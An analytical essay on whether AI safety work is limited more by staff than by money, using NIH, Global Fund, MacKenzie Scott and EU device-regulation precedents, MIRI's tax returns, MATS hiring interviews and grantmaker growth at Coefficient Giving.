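The harm to young researchers is better documented, though the doubling caused only part of it. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. By the 2000s there were more postdocs, and no more than 20% to 30% of them could expect an academic research job. The average age at which scientists won their first standard NIH grant had been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen do not blame the doubling for that trend, but they criticise the NIH for using none of the new money to improve young scientists' prospects.

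The National Science Foundation, another American agency, wanted researchers to save time by writing fewer proposals, so between 1997 and 2006 it raised its average award by 72% and the number of awards by only 13%. Proposals increased from 19,935 to 31,514, and the share funded fell from 30% to 21%. By the end of the period, the average winner was submitting 2.2 proposals per award, up from 1.7. Scientists also have to review one another's proposals, so the policy led them to spend more time on both writing and reviewing.

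### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A funder who can't wait for new graduates can try to attract established scientists from neighbouring subjects. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH grant competitions to estimate how much this costs. Scientists propose their own ideas for most NIH grants, but in these competitions the agency chose a fairly narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and set aside about $2 million to $3 million for it.

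Myers had data on who applied to each competition and what they had published before. To measure how close their earlier work was to the topic, he used an algorithm that compares the terms in two texts and gives rare terms more weight. He assumed that scientists enter a competition when the money they can expect from it, given the number of rivals, is worth more to them than the trouble of changing direction. Under this assumption, he could use their decisions about whether to apply to infer how they weigh money against changing direction.

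In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) found that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to her past work. That is a small step. In his example, someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and she would want the fourfold increase to work instead on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers estimated that a 30% change in subject, which is common in the data, would require roughly $4 million, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

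Closeness to the topic mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder would therefore do better to look for the few people already doing similar work than to offer large sums to everyone else.

These estimates may overstate how reluctant scientists generally are to change subjects. NIH staff told Myers that they often use the competitions to fill gaps in the research they fund, and these gaps are topics that scientists had avoided for other reasons. A single piece of biomedical equipment also often costs more than $100,000 and can become useless when a scientist changes subject. The $4 million would fund research rather than pay the scientist personally, so some of it would produce work that the funder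 wants.

Myers also tested whether the grants changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years. The competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset their extra cost.

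Myers knew of no grant made solely to let a scientist change her laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always want research in return, so scientists must learn the new subject in their own time or on money meant for something else. A grant that covered an experienced researcher's salary for a year of retraining would be unusual in most fields, but it would pay directly for the change of focus that Myers found to be expensive.

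### Health grants that countries could not spend

The Global Fund gives countries money to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. It tracks each grant's absorption rate, which is the share of the grant's budget that has been spent. A country that spends $21 million of a three-year budget of $30 million has a rate of 70%.

The rate is easy to distort by extending the grant. If the same country gets a fourth year and spends the remaining $9 million in it, the rate becomes 100%, though average spending has only risen from $7 million to $7.5 million a year. Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund, is quoted in Devex's *How the Global Fund helped countries spend its grants faster* as calling extensions "the classic way countries fudge the figures". The fund told countries it would not keep granting them. A fixed end date gives officials a reason to spend sooner and makes the rate comparable across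 grants.

Some countries underspent because their institutions were too weak or their staff lacked technical knowledge, and others because an election or a natural disaster interrupted the work. But Sands also described good reasons for underspending. For example, when the fund negotiates a lower price for medicines, a country can treat everyone it planned to and still have money left.

Auditors ran into the same difficulty. Aidspan's *Improvements in Controls Needed to Ensure Monitoring of Global Fund Grants* reports that the Global Fund's inspector general found several grants that had the highest performance rating but had spent as little as 25% of their money. Other donors might have paid for some of the results, or the country might have reported progress towards national targets that the grant only partly supported. The ratings might also have been wrong.

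Comparing grants reveals more about the role of staff than looking at any single absorption rate. Aidspan, which monitors the Global Fund, reports that absorption problems are most evident in countries with difficult conditions, in grants that buy fewer commodities, and where governments carry out the work. Medicines and mosquito nets can be bought with a purchase order, while training nurses or improving a laboratory requires months of work by skilled people. In Niger, a charity managed the malaria grant and did well, while absorption of the HIV and tuberculosis grants was low. Campbell White concludes in *Global Fund Grants to the Republic of Niger* that non-governmental recipients seem better at carrying out grants. The diseases and tasks also differed, so Niger alone cannot show how much the choice of manager mattered.

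Additional emergency money did not remove these limits. In 2024 the Global Fund's inspector general reported that countries were still slow to spend what they had received for COVID-19, even though the fund was monitoring its use. A year later the fund was short of money, and Aidspan reports that it cut $1.43 billion from current grants in six and a half weeks. The inspector general then listed as a main risk that countries would spend more than was available. A country that had spent years building up its capacity to use grants could suddenly run short of money.

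### Charities that used sudden gifts well

MacKenzie Scott gave American charities and other nonprofits $19.2 billion in about five years, usually in large gifts with no conditions on their use. Many foundation staff expected that small organisations would be unable to manage so much money, that other donors would leave, or that recipients would expand and then collapse when the gift ran out.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that advises foundations, followed the recipients for three years and found little of this. In the first year, 277 of more than 700 nonprofits answered its survey. For nearly 90% of them, the gift was the largest unrestricted donation they had ever received, according to Fortune (2022), and 98% were using it to improve existing programmes and start new ones. The centre sent its second survey to 1,545 organisations. Those that replied had met few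 problems, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds* (2023). The centre's final report, *Breaking the Mold* (2025), drew on answers from 813 recipients and 243 foundation leaders.

Most of this evidence is self-reported, and a director has little reason to tell a researcher that she wasted the largest gift in her organisation's history. More than 60% of the organisations in the first survey did not answer, and those in difficulty may have been less likely to respond. Scott also chose whom to support, presumably favouring organisations that looked able to use the money.

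In the final study, the Center for Effective Philanthropy partly checked these answers by comparing the recipients' tax filings with those of similar organisations that had received no gift from Scott. Filings can confirm that a charity became larger or financially stronger, but they can't show whether its work improved. The comparison also can't fully account for how Scott chose recipients, because she may have noticed strengths that don't appear in a tax return.

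The recipients had an advantage over a Global Fund country because they had no deadline for spending the money. An organisation could put half its gift in the bank and report that its finances were more stable. Saving part of a large gift is sensible, but that half has not yet paid for any additional work. It also takes longer to find out what happens when the money runs out. According to Fortune (2025), the centre says that the full effects could take decades to understand.

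Even so, the study is good evidence that sudden money does not usually harm an organisation. Many of the recipients had probably been limited by a lack of money. The study is much weaker evidence about organisations that need rare specialists, because the published results do not separate recipients by how hard their staff were to find.

### Compulsory assessment without enough assessors

Medical device companies in the European Union must pay an outside organisation, called a notified body, to check most products that carry more than a low risk. Notified bodies are mostly private, and governments decide which ones are qualified. In 2017 the EU passed the Medical Device Regulation, which required better clinical evidence from manufacturers and made notified bodies qualify again under stricter rules. The regulation applied from May 2021, and certificates from the old system were to expire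 by May 2024.

By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The European Commission reported these figures in January 2023 and proposed postponing the deadlines, because hospitals might otherwise lose devices they needed. Two months later the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others, provided the manufacturer applied by May 2024 and met some other conditions.

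Some of the 6,130 outstanding applications had only just arrived and were not late. The Commission also said that many manufacturers were poorly prepared, which slows an assessment however many assessors there are. But the notified bodies clearly had enough paying customers, because manufacturers had to buy the assessments to stay on the market. The law had also given the notified bodies years of notice. They still could not qualify and recruit fast enough, so the EU let devices stay on sale under the old certificates for longer. A law that required audits of AI companies could run into the same problem if its deadline came before there were enough auditors.

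### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety has few experienced specialists, as biomedical research had a limited number of principal investigators, but a much larger pool of people who could become juniors. A surge in funding would therefore most likely have the same result as at the NIH, adding many juniors but few people to direct them. Senior recruits from other fields would help, and Myers's results suggest that people in close subjects, such as computer security, would move for far smaller offers than people in more distant ones. They would also have little specialised equipment to abandon, so his estimates for biomedical scientists may be too high for them. No comparable study of researchers moving into AI safety seems to exist.

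The NIH was so large that its budget could affect what biomedical scientists earned everywhere. AI safety philanthropy funds only a small share of machine learning jobs, and AI companies with far more money compete for the same people. Doubling philanthropic grants should therefore have little effect on the general pay of machine learning engineers, though it could raise pay for the few who have led safety research. The greater danger for nonprofits is a pay rise that starts at the companies. Nonprofits could then lose staff or have to pay more for them even if their own budgets had not changed, as happened to the computer manufacturers Goolsbee described. Few of the charities in the Scott study are likely to have competed for staff with such wealthy employers.

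Freeman and Van Reenen's advice to grow slowly is weaker when the work is needed soon. In the earlier example, a field of 1,000 scientists could add 500 people over five years or over ten. After five years, the fast route has produced 6,500 scientist-years of work and the slow one 5,750, a gain of 13% before subtracting the work lost to extra disruption. In basic biology, where a discovery is usually about as useful in 2035 as in 2030, that gain may not justify the disruption. Someone who thinks the most important decisions about AI will be made within five years could reasonably accept a good deal of disruption to get the work sooner.

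Safety groups would still need money to support their staff when the surge ended. That end could also be more abrupt than the end of the NIH's growth if AI companies' share prices fell. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested that each research grant include extra money that universities would have to save for supporting researchers when budgets level off. A safety group with a budget of $24 million a year could set some of it aside without waiting for its funders. If it saved 10% for three years, it would employ 72 people at $300,000 each instead of 80. When the grants ended, it could keep 24 of them for another year.

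## Measures that show whether an organisation can use its budget

A safety group may end the year with unspent money because it could not find anyone to hire, or because it saved a tenth of its grant for years with less funding. Its accounts may look the same in either case. Most other signs of a staff shortage are just as ambiguous, so a donor needs several measures and some idea of what else could explain each one.

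### Unspent money

A donor needs both the spending and the budget to calculate an absorption rate. Accounts and tax returns give the spending, but the budget usually appears only in plans and grant agreements. Outsiders often use annual income in place of the budget, which can badly mislead them. Under American accounting rules, a nonprofit generally records an unconditional three-year grant as income as soon as the funder promises it. A group that receives such a grant of $6 million and spends $2 million in the first year, exactly as planned, seems to have absorbed only 33%. Lower prices can also reduce the rate, as they did for some Global Fund countries.

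Underspending is clearer evidence of a staff shortage if it recurs every year and comes mainly from the salary budget, while the group spends its rent and equipment budgets in full. But a group that spends nearly all its money may still be short of staff, because if it cannot hire, it may raise pay or move to a better office instead.

Months of reserves are the money an organisation is free to spend, divided by its monthly spending. A group with $12 million that spends $500,000 a month has 24 months of reserves, or about 12 if it plans to double in size next year. A group that is short of staff may build up reserves year after year while its hiring plan stays the same. But reserves also grow when a large gift arrives, investments do well, or the board decides to hold more because the group depends on a single funder.

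### Open posts, empty places and queues

The vacancy rate is the number of open posts divided by all posts, filled and open. A group with 40 staff and 10 open posts has a rate of 20%. Time to fill is the number of days between advertising a post and a candidate accepting it. Employers have both figures in their records, while outsiders must estimate them from job boards and staff pages.

In a steady state, the number of open posts equals the number filled each month times the average number of months it takes to fill one. A group that hires two people a month and takes three months to fill each post will have six open posts simply because it is growing. If it still hires two a month but has twelve open posts, each search is taking six months on average, which is more worrying.

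Slow searches can also come from low pay, an unrealistic job description, or a manager who takes weeks to read applications. A low vacancy rate can mislead too, because some employers recruit through friends and never advertise, and a director who gives up on finding a head of research may take down the advert. The average time to fill leaves out that failed search because it covers only filled posts. A donor should therefore ask how many searches the organisation has abandoned, and whether the people it wanted went elsewhere for more money or never applied.

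For training programmes, the equivalent of the vacancy rate is the share of funded places left unfilled. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. The reason may be a shortage of good applicants or of mentors. But the review also reports that selection methods are unreliable and that staff at popular programmes have little time for each application. Some places may therefore be empty because programmes turned away good candidates.

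For grantmakers and auditors, the nearest equivalent is waiting time, from a grant application to a decision or from a request for an audit to the final report. An auditor who finishes two audits a month and has twelve in the queue will keep a new client waiting about six months. If the queue grows while the auditor's staff are fully occupied, the auditor probably has too few staff. Clients may also cause delays by sending documents late or withholding access to a model. The auditor can distinguish these delays from a staff shortage by recording how many days each case spent waiting for the client. Grants may take months simply because a funder makes decisions only twice a year.

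The supervision ratio is the number of juniors per supervisor, calculated from organisation charts and staff lists. If it rises from four to eight, supervisors may be scarce, or the juniors may have become experienced enough to need less help. A group with a low ratio can still be short of supervisors if it has stopped hiring juniors because nobody has time to supervise them. Job titles are also a poor guide to who supervises. Asking juniors how many hours a week somebody senior spends on their work would give a better measure.

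### How much of a larger budget goes to people

Suppose an organisation's spending rises from $10 million to $20 million while its staff grows from 40 to 50. Headcount has grown by a factor of 1.25, and spending per head by a factor of 1.6, from $250,000 to $400,000. These factors multiply to give the doubling in spending (1.25 × 1.6 = 2). Logarithms turn the product into a sum, ln 1.25 + ln 1.6 = ln 2, or 0.223 + 0.470 = 0.693. On this scale, headcount accounts for 0.223/0.693, or 32%, of the growth in spending, and higher spending per head accounts for the other 68%.

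The log scale avoids having to choose between the old and new spending per head. A calculation in dollars would require that choice. Ten more people cost $2.5 million at the old spending per head and $4 million at the new one, which is either 25% or 40% of the extra $10 million.

It is tempting to treat the other 68% as pay inflation. But the same totals fit an organisation that gave nobody a raise and bought a lot of compute:

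| | Before | After, with more compute | After, with higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Pay per person | $200,000 | $200,000 | $360,000 |
| Total pay | $8 million | $10 million | $18 million |
| Compute and other costs | $2 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| Total spending | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |

American nonprofits list wages separately on their tax returns, so a reader can often tell these cases apart. Average pay can still rise without anyone getting a raise if the new staff are more senior than the existing staff. Heavy spending on compute does not prove that staff are plentiful, since a group that cannot hire may buy compute instead.

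### Finished work and changed decisions

Finished work per person is the number of completed papers, tests, audits or tools divided by the average number of full-time staff. Publication lists and software releases provide the count. The figure can fall when supervisors are scarce, because juniors may start projects that nobody helps them finish.

Output per person falls even in a healthy group if it has just expanded. If 20 researchers finish 10 papers a year and the group hires 20 more who each need 18 months to complete anything, output per person drops from 0.5 to 0.25 papers in the first year. Measured output can also fall because a group has moved to longer projects or is keeping its results confidential. Measuring what share of the projects begun in a given year were finished two years later removes much of the distortion.

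A donor can ask what share of an organisation's finished projects changed a decision that someone outside the organisation can identify, such as by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or introducing a new rule. This helps show whether anybody used the work, which a count of papers does not. The evidence comes from companies' safety reports, regulators' documents and interviews with the people who made the decisions. A share near zero may mean that a shortage of skilled staff made the work poor or late, or that companies ignored good work. But a sound test that finds no danger may rightly leave a decision unchanged, and a company that cites a report may have decided before reading it. The effect of a test is easier to judge if the company states beforehand which result would change its plans.

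### A nonprofit that set out to double its research team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. It published its hiring plans and later their results, and its tax returns are public. At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) planned to add about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It expected the amount it could spend productively to rise in proportion to the research staff it added. It had also made hiring easier. Until then, new researchers had to fit its research taste extremely closely, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018).

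The next table uses the tax returns in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Reserves here are net assets divided by spending in the same year.

| Year | Income | Spending | Spending as a share of income | Net assets at year end | Months of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $5.9 million | $2.1 million | 36% | $7.6 million | 43 |
| 2018 | $5.7 million | $3.7 million | 64% | $8.9 million | 29 |
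| 2019 | $4.8 million | $6.1 million | 127% | $8.6 million | 17 |
| 2020 | $7.8 million | $7.7 million | 98% | $9.6 million | 15 |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million | 27% | $29.6 million | 52 |
| 2022 | $1.9 million | $5.3 million | 279% | $23.8 million | 54 |

MIRI looks badly short of staff in the 2017 row because it received a large amount of cryptocurrency that December, when prices were high, and had little time to spend it before the year ended. At its 2019 rate of spending, its reserves would have lasted 15 months, slightly less than the 18 months it was aiming for.

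MIRI's first estimate of its 2017 spending was also misleading. MIRI estimated that it had spent $1.9 million, less than the $2.1 million to $2.5 million it had forecast in April, and attributed the shortfall to staff turnover. A year later, MIRI (2018) corrected the figure to $2.1 million, which was within the forecast.

MIRI hired slowly in 2018, adding three research staff when an even pace would have brought in five, yet it spent 31% more than planned. A donor who looked only at the absorption rate would have concluded that MIRI had no trouble using money. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) explains where the extra money went. MIRI ran eight recruitment workshops, paid about $170,000 for nine interns, and raised the salaries of some staff who earned well below market rates. It also spent about $300,000 on securing and fitting out a new office, whose lease began two months before MIRI could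 move in.

Some of this spending built capacity. One person from the 2018 workshops joined the staff, four became interns, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. By the end of 2019 the research team had grown by eight, and a ninth person due in February would bring the total to 20 (MIRI, 2019). MIRI had come close to its target, so a donor who judged it by its unfilled posts in late 2018 would have been too pessimistic.

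These figures imply that MIRI's research staff grew from 11 at the end of 2017 to 19 at the end of 2019, a factor of 1.73. Annual spending grew by a factor of 2.85, so research staff account for about 52% of the growth on a log scale. Compute probably explains little of the rest, because wages made up 55% of spending in 2017 and 53% in 2019. Raises, senior recruits and additional support staff are more likely explanations. One programmer earned about $429,000 in 2019, 7% of MIRI's spending that year.

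The employee counts in tax returns are less reliable. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists 26 employees for 2018, and Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists 31 for 2021. Spending rose by a factor of 1.86 between those years, so the increase in staff seems to account for only 28% of the growth. But the return counts everyone who worked there at any time in the year. If the 26 include all nine interns, who stayed about two and a half months each, MIRI had the equivalent of about 19 full-time staff in 2018, and the share of growth explained by staff rises to 80%. The 2021 count may also include short-term staff.

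MIRI's output was also hard to judge from outside. Scott Garrabrant, who led one of its research programmes, predicted how much progress it would make in each of five areas in 2018. He later rated the published work as falling short of his predictions in three areas and matching them in two. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than he expected, and it warned readers not to treat the ratings as a measure of its overall progress.

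MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) quotes Nate Soares, then its executive director, as saying that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. More engineers would probably have added little then, because MIRI's leaders no longer had a plan they believed in.

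Donors then gave MIRI $25.8 million in 2021, and by the end of that year its reserves had reached 52 months of spending. MIRI (2024) attributes its lack of need for new money to the large gifts of 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced research ambitions, although the reserves look even more like a sign of a staff shortage than the 2017 figure did. MIRI may still have been short of researchers with a promising new direction, but no one could have learned that from its tax returns or job adverts.

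An organisation may not be able to spend all of its reserve freely. At the end of 2024, MIRI had net assets of $15.2 million, which would have covered 28 months at that year's rate of spending. But donors had put restrictions on $6.3 million of this, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025). The unrestricted part would have lasted 17 months.

### Room for more funding

These measures all describe money that an organisation already has. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, estimates a charity's room for more funding before donors give. This is the amount the charity could use well in a coming period, beyond what it would have anyway. Suppose a charity could use $6 million well next year, expects $4 million from other donors, and holds $1 million more in reserves than it needs. Its room for more funding is $1 million, however good its work is. If a donor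 gives it $3 million, most of the gift will pay for later years or replace money that others would have given.

A group that depends on scarce staff cannot be sure how much money it can use. Suppose it is equally likely to fill four posts or ten, at $300,000 each, so it will be able to use either $1.2 million or $3 million. A donor could give $1.2 million now and promise to pay the other $1.8 million as the group makes the additional hires. The group could then make offers with confidence, and the donor's money would not sit unused in the group's account if the search failed.

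In its 2017 appeal, MIRI estimated its room for more funding. It calculated that $625,000 would pay for its hiring plan in 2018, $850,000 would pay for both years of the plan, and $1.25 million would let it hire faster or offer higher salaries. Donors gave $2.5 million, twice the highest target. MIRI later wrote that it had found more good uses for the surplus than it expected, though it was judging its own spending. It hired only slightly fewer people than it had forecast. The larger uncertainty was whether the research would succeed, which an estimate of room for more funding doesn't capture unless somebody also judges the plan.

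A charity that wants donations has a reason to overstate its room for more funding, though in 2017 MIRI told long-time supporters that it might be a better year than usual to consider other projects. Room for more funding also depends on what other funders do. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which left the other half for other donors to fill whether or not MIRI could find staff.

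### Telling the obstacles apart

An organisation can face several obstacles at once, and removing one may expose the next. The last column of this table gives a question for the organisation's director that can help identify which obstacle matters most now.

| Main obstacle | Money | Posts | Work | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of staff | Goes unspent, or into higher pay | Stay open despite competitive pay | Projects wait for someone able to do or supervise them | Which stalled projects would restart if one more senior person joined? |
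| Lack of money | Runs short, with small reserves | Good candidates are available, but the group can't pay them | Projects are ready, with people named for each | Who could start next month if the grant arrived today? |
| Lack of access | Goes unspent although the team is in place | Mostly filled | Testers wait for a model, data or permission | What could the present staff finish if they had access tomorrow? |
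| Lack of priority | Goes to other departments | Few safety posts exist, or managers move safety staff elsewhere | Good findings change no decisions | What has the organisation delayed or given up for safety? |

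## What AI safety employers and funders report

In the last three months of 2025, MATS Research asked people who hire and fund in AI safety which staff they needed and why they had trouble finding them. MATS runs a mentoring programme for new researchers and wanted to prepare them better for jobs. John Teichman carried out all 23 interviews, mostly with founders, hiring managers and people who lead teams or programmes. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, to cover funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, commercial safety firms and government bodies. Most interviews concerned technical research, so the findings on policy jobs come from only a few people.

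The main finding was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Even organisations that could afford to hire held back, because each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the work gets worse. They looked instead for people who needed almost no supervision, could choose their own research problems and would contribute straight away. A few larger organisations had supervisors to spare but no permission to add posts.

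Refusing to train people makes sense for a single organisation but can hurt the field. An organisation without juniors has nobody to promote to supervisor, so if most organisations refuse, they compete for existing supervisors without adding new ones.

Because a poor hire takes up supervisors' scarce time, employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to praise from a trusted colleague, than to publications or interviews. Ordinary academic references counted for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers valued fellowships, which are temporary research posts that typically last about three months, because they could watch somebody work. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which could screen four or five times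 as many people but would produce less research.

Employers who mainly trust people they know will overlook some able people they don't. Part of the shortage that interviewees described may therefore be a shortage of people they already knew. To address this, MATS proposes that each fellow's mentor write a standard evaluation covering qualities such as independence, speed and judgement about which research to pursue. This would take little effort and might help a good fellow persuade an employer who has never met the mentor.

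MATS describes its results as impressions from interviews, not measurements. It doesn't report how many interviewees named supervision as their main problem, or how many juniors they would hire if one more senior person joined. MATS also has an interest in the finding, because it depends on donations, including from Coefficient Giving and Longview, and its write-up ends with a request for more. Employers would benefit too if someone else paid to train their future staff. The finding is plausible because it matches what happened to biomedical laboratories when the NIH budget doubled, but 23 interviews can't show how large the shortage is.

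### How thousands of applicants and a staff shortage can coexist

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring evidence, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although some leave places empty. If every fellowship accepted 3%, there would be about 67,000 to 83,000 applications. There would be fewer applicants than that, because people apply to several fellowships.

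Employers can turn away most of these fellows and still be short of staff, as an imaginary field of 1,400 people illustrates. With four juniors per supervisor, the field has 280 supervisors and 1,120 juniors. If 15% of the juniors become able to supervise during the year, there will be 448 supervisors, who can direct 1,792 juniors. The field still has 952 of its old juniors, which leaves 840 places for newcomers. If 1,800 fellows look for safety jobs that year, more than half will not find one. If each newcomer needs twice as much supervision as an established junior, there are only 420 places, and more than three-quarters of the fellows will not find a job. Every organisation in the field could still have a vacancy for a senior researcher and get no suitable applicants.

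The record of earlier fellows fits the interviewees' account less well. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded a safety organisation. A less reliable summary of several other programmes suggests a similar share. If the 2026 fellows did as well, employers would take on 1,600 to 2,000 of them, and the lack of supervision could hardly be as severe as the interviewees said. But MATS is unusually prestigious, and its earlier alumni looked for work when programmes were producing fewer fellows. The share of 2026 fellows with a safety job a year later would be a much better test than more interviews.

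Fellowships also train people for only some of the jobs. By one count, only about seven prepare people for jobs other than research, with some 300 fellows in 2026. Senior operations staff, such as a head of operations or a chief of staff, seem particularly hard to find, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Hiring a good one may let an organisation add several researchers, because somebody can then run recruitment, contracts and payroll. Accountants and lawyers can come from any industry, but programme managers are harder to replace because they usually need to know the field. Employers who want both experience and commitment to AI safety say they mostly meet committed juniors or experienced people who do not care much about the cause.

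Adverts for general posts attract hundreds of applicants, but employers find hardly any of them suitable. One reader of the review doubted that suitable people are so rare. The environmental movement, trade unions and health campaigns have employed organisers for decades, and tens of thousands of people do such work. If safety groups recruit mainly among people they know, failed searches are weak evidence of how many good candidates exist. Computer security looks like a clearer case of missing training. Nearly half of the AI company posts on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, required security skills, and very few programmes teach them to people entering AI safety.

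The review relies heavily on MATS for its account of research jobs, so it does not independently confirm the MATS interviews. Its section on grantmakers draws mostly on writing by Coefficient Giving's staff. For operations, its author added five unpublished interviews with senior professionals. She found almost no public information on hiring at policy organisations. She also told readers that she had been in the field for four months. So there is more evidence for the shortage of research supervisors than for the other shortages, but much of it comes from one organisation, MATS.

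### What happened when a funder tripled its team

Grantmaking allows a rough test of what people in the field say about shortages, because money granted is easier to count than good research. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the team responsible tripled in about a year. The team had three people investigating grants in late 2025, which implies it had one about a year earlier.

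| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety grants | $40 million | over $140 million |
| Grant investigators, implied or reported | 1 | 3 |
| Grants per investigator | $40 million | about $47 million |

Grants per investigator rose by about 17% when the funder went from one investigator to three. If it had been short of good projects rather than staff, three investigators would have shared roughly the same projects that one had handled, or about $13 million each at the 2024 total. The funder's staff also judged that the range of impact per dollar had stayed about the same, so they did not think the extra money was going to worse projects. Taken at face value, the figures mean that good projects had gone unexamined for lack of staff.

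The totals are consistent with several other explanations. Some of the growth may have come from renewals. A funder that already knows a group can raise its grant from $2 million to $6 million in much less time than it would need to assess three new groups at $2 million each. The average grant may also have grown for other reasons, such as higher spending on compute. In either case, dollars per grantmaker would rise even if each person assessed no more proposals than before.

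The supply of applicants also changed. AI safety attracted more researchers during those two years, and the team was planning an open call for proposals while it was hiring. A single grantmaker with a larger budget and an open call might have moved more than $40 million. The larger budget could even have caused the hiring, if the donors first decided to spend more and the funder then hired people to handle it. Dividing by headcount is also crude. If the two new people arrived midway through 2025, the team averaged two people that year and moved $70 million per person.

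The judgement on impact is the weakest part of the evidence, because the people who made it had chosen the grants and few projects funded in 2025 could have finished by the end of that year. A stronger test, which no one appears to have run, would use proposals that a funder rejected only because it lacked time to investigate them. Another donor could fund a random half of these, and outside reviewers could compare the results with those of the proposals the first funder supported.

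Other funders have grown similarly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving for another funder in 2026, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. He produced the range in about twenty minutes and had low confidence in it. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included people who lead programmes or advise donors. If 30 to 60 people handled the $1.6 billion in the forum estimate for 2026, each would handle $27 million to $53 million on average.

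ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, puts Western AI safety philanthropy much lower, at $250 million to $600 million a year, which would mean $4 million to $20 million per grantmaker. The higher total looks more realistic for 2026, because Coefficient Giving alone expected to give about $1 billion in AI grants. Luke Muehlhauser (2026) gave that figure in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* when he advertised for new staff in May. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

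### What another grantmaker is worth

A person who costs $300,000 and moves $30 million is worth much less than $30 million, even though her cost is only 1% of the money. Muehlhauser wrote that if Coefficient Giving hires one person fewer, the money she would have moved usually stays in an account for another year. The loss is therefore mostly delay.

The effect of waiting depends on how fast safety work loses value and how fast the money grows. If work done a year later is worth 20% less and the investments earn 8%, waiting a year preserves 86% of the value (0.8 × 1.08). On $30 million, that is a loss of about $4 million, more than ten times the grantmaker's cost. If the investments double, as assumed in the $7 billion estimate, waiting does 60% more good (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). But the funder then has $60 million to give away and needs even more grantmakers. A funder that keeps waiting for its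 investments to grow has to believe that it can hire those grantmakers before it is too late for the work to matter.

The fortune behind Coefficient Giving has been growing faster than its owners, Moskovitz and Tuna, give it away. They want to donate the vast majority of it as quickly as they can, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They gave more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year and still had about $11 billion in Moskovitz's name and another $10 billion in their foundation. That is a rate of about 3% a year, so any higher return would have increased what was left. A shortage of AI safety grantmakers can explain only part of this, because the largest share of their giving has gone to global health, where a donor can buy more mosquito nets with little extra staff.

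How much money a grantmaker can give out also depends on the kind of grant. Muehlhauser described reviewing applications, renewing and enlarging existing grants, and creating new organisations. To create one, a grantmaker decides which important job nobody is doing, looks for a founder and helps that person start. This takes far more time per dollar, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls partly to free staff for this work. Open Philanthropy had likewise warned applicants on an earlier page that it might stop accepting proposals if it lacked people to assess them.

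Closing an open call saves a funder time, but it also stops strangers from proposing ideas the funder would not have thought of. This loss is hard to see from outside. If the organisations that grantmakers create turn out no better than those that would have applied on their own, the funder has made its own staff shortage worse.

### A shortage of staff or a very high bar

Funders have sometimes found too few projects to support. Peter Favaloro, then setting up the technical team at Open Philanthropy, agreed in a forum comment that a lack of grantmakers had limited its technical safety grants. But when he and his colleagues looked for the opportunities they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. The later growth to $140 million is consistent with this if the new staff spent much of their time helping to create projects that had not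 been ready before.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls struggling to find worthy applicants when he first recommended grants for the fund in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many good ones were outgrowing what the fund could support. A lack of money, at least from this fund, limited those applicants in the same year that Coefficient Giving described a shortage of grantmakers.

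In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Scott Alexander, another blogger, said he could not see how Coefficient Giving could have too few people to give away its money while AI safety organisations still wanted more. He named five, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. Granting them that $50 million would not seem to require many new staff, since the funder already knew most of them.

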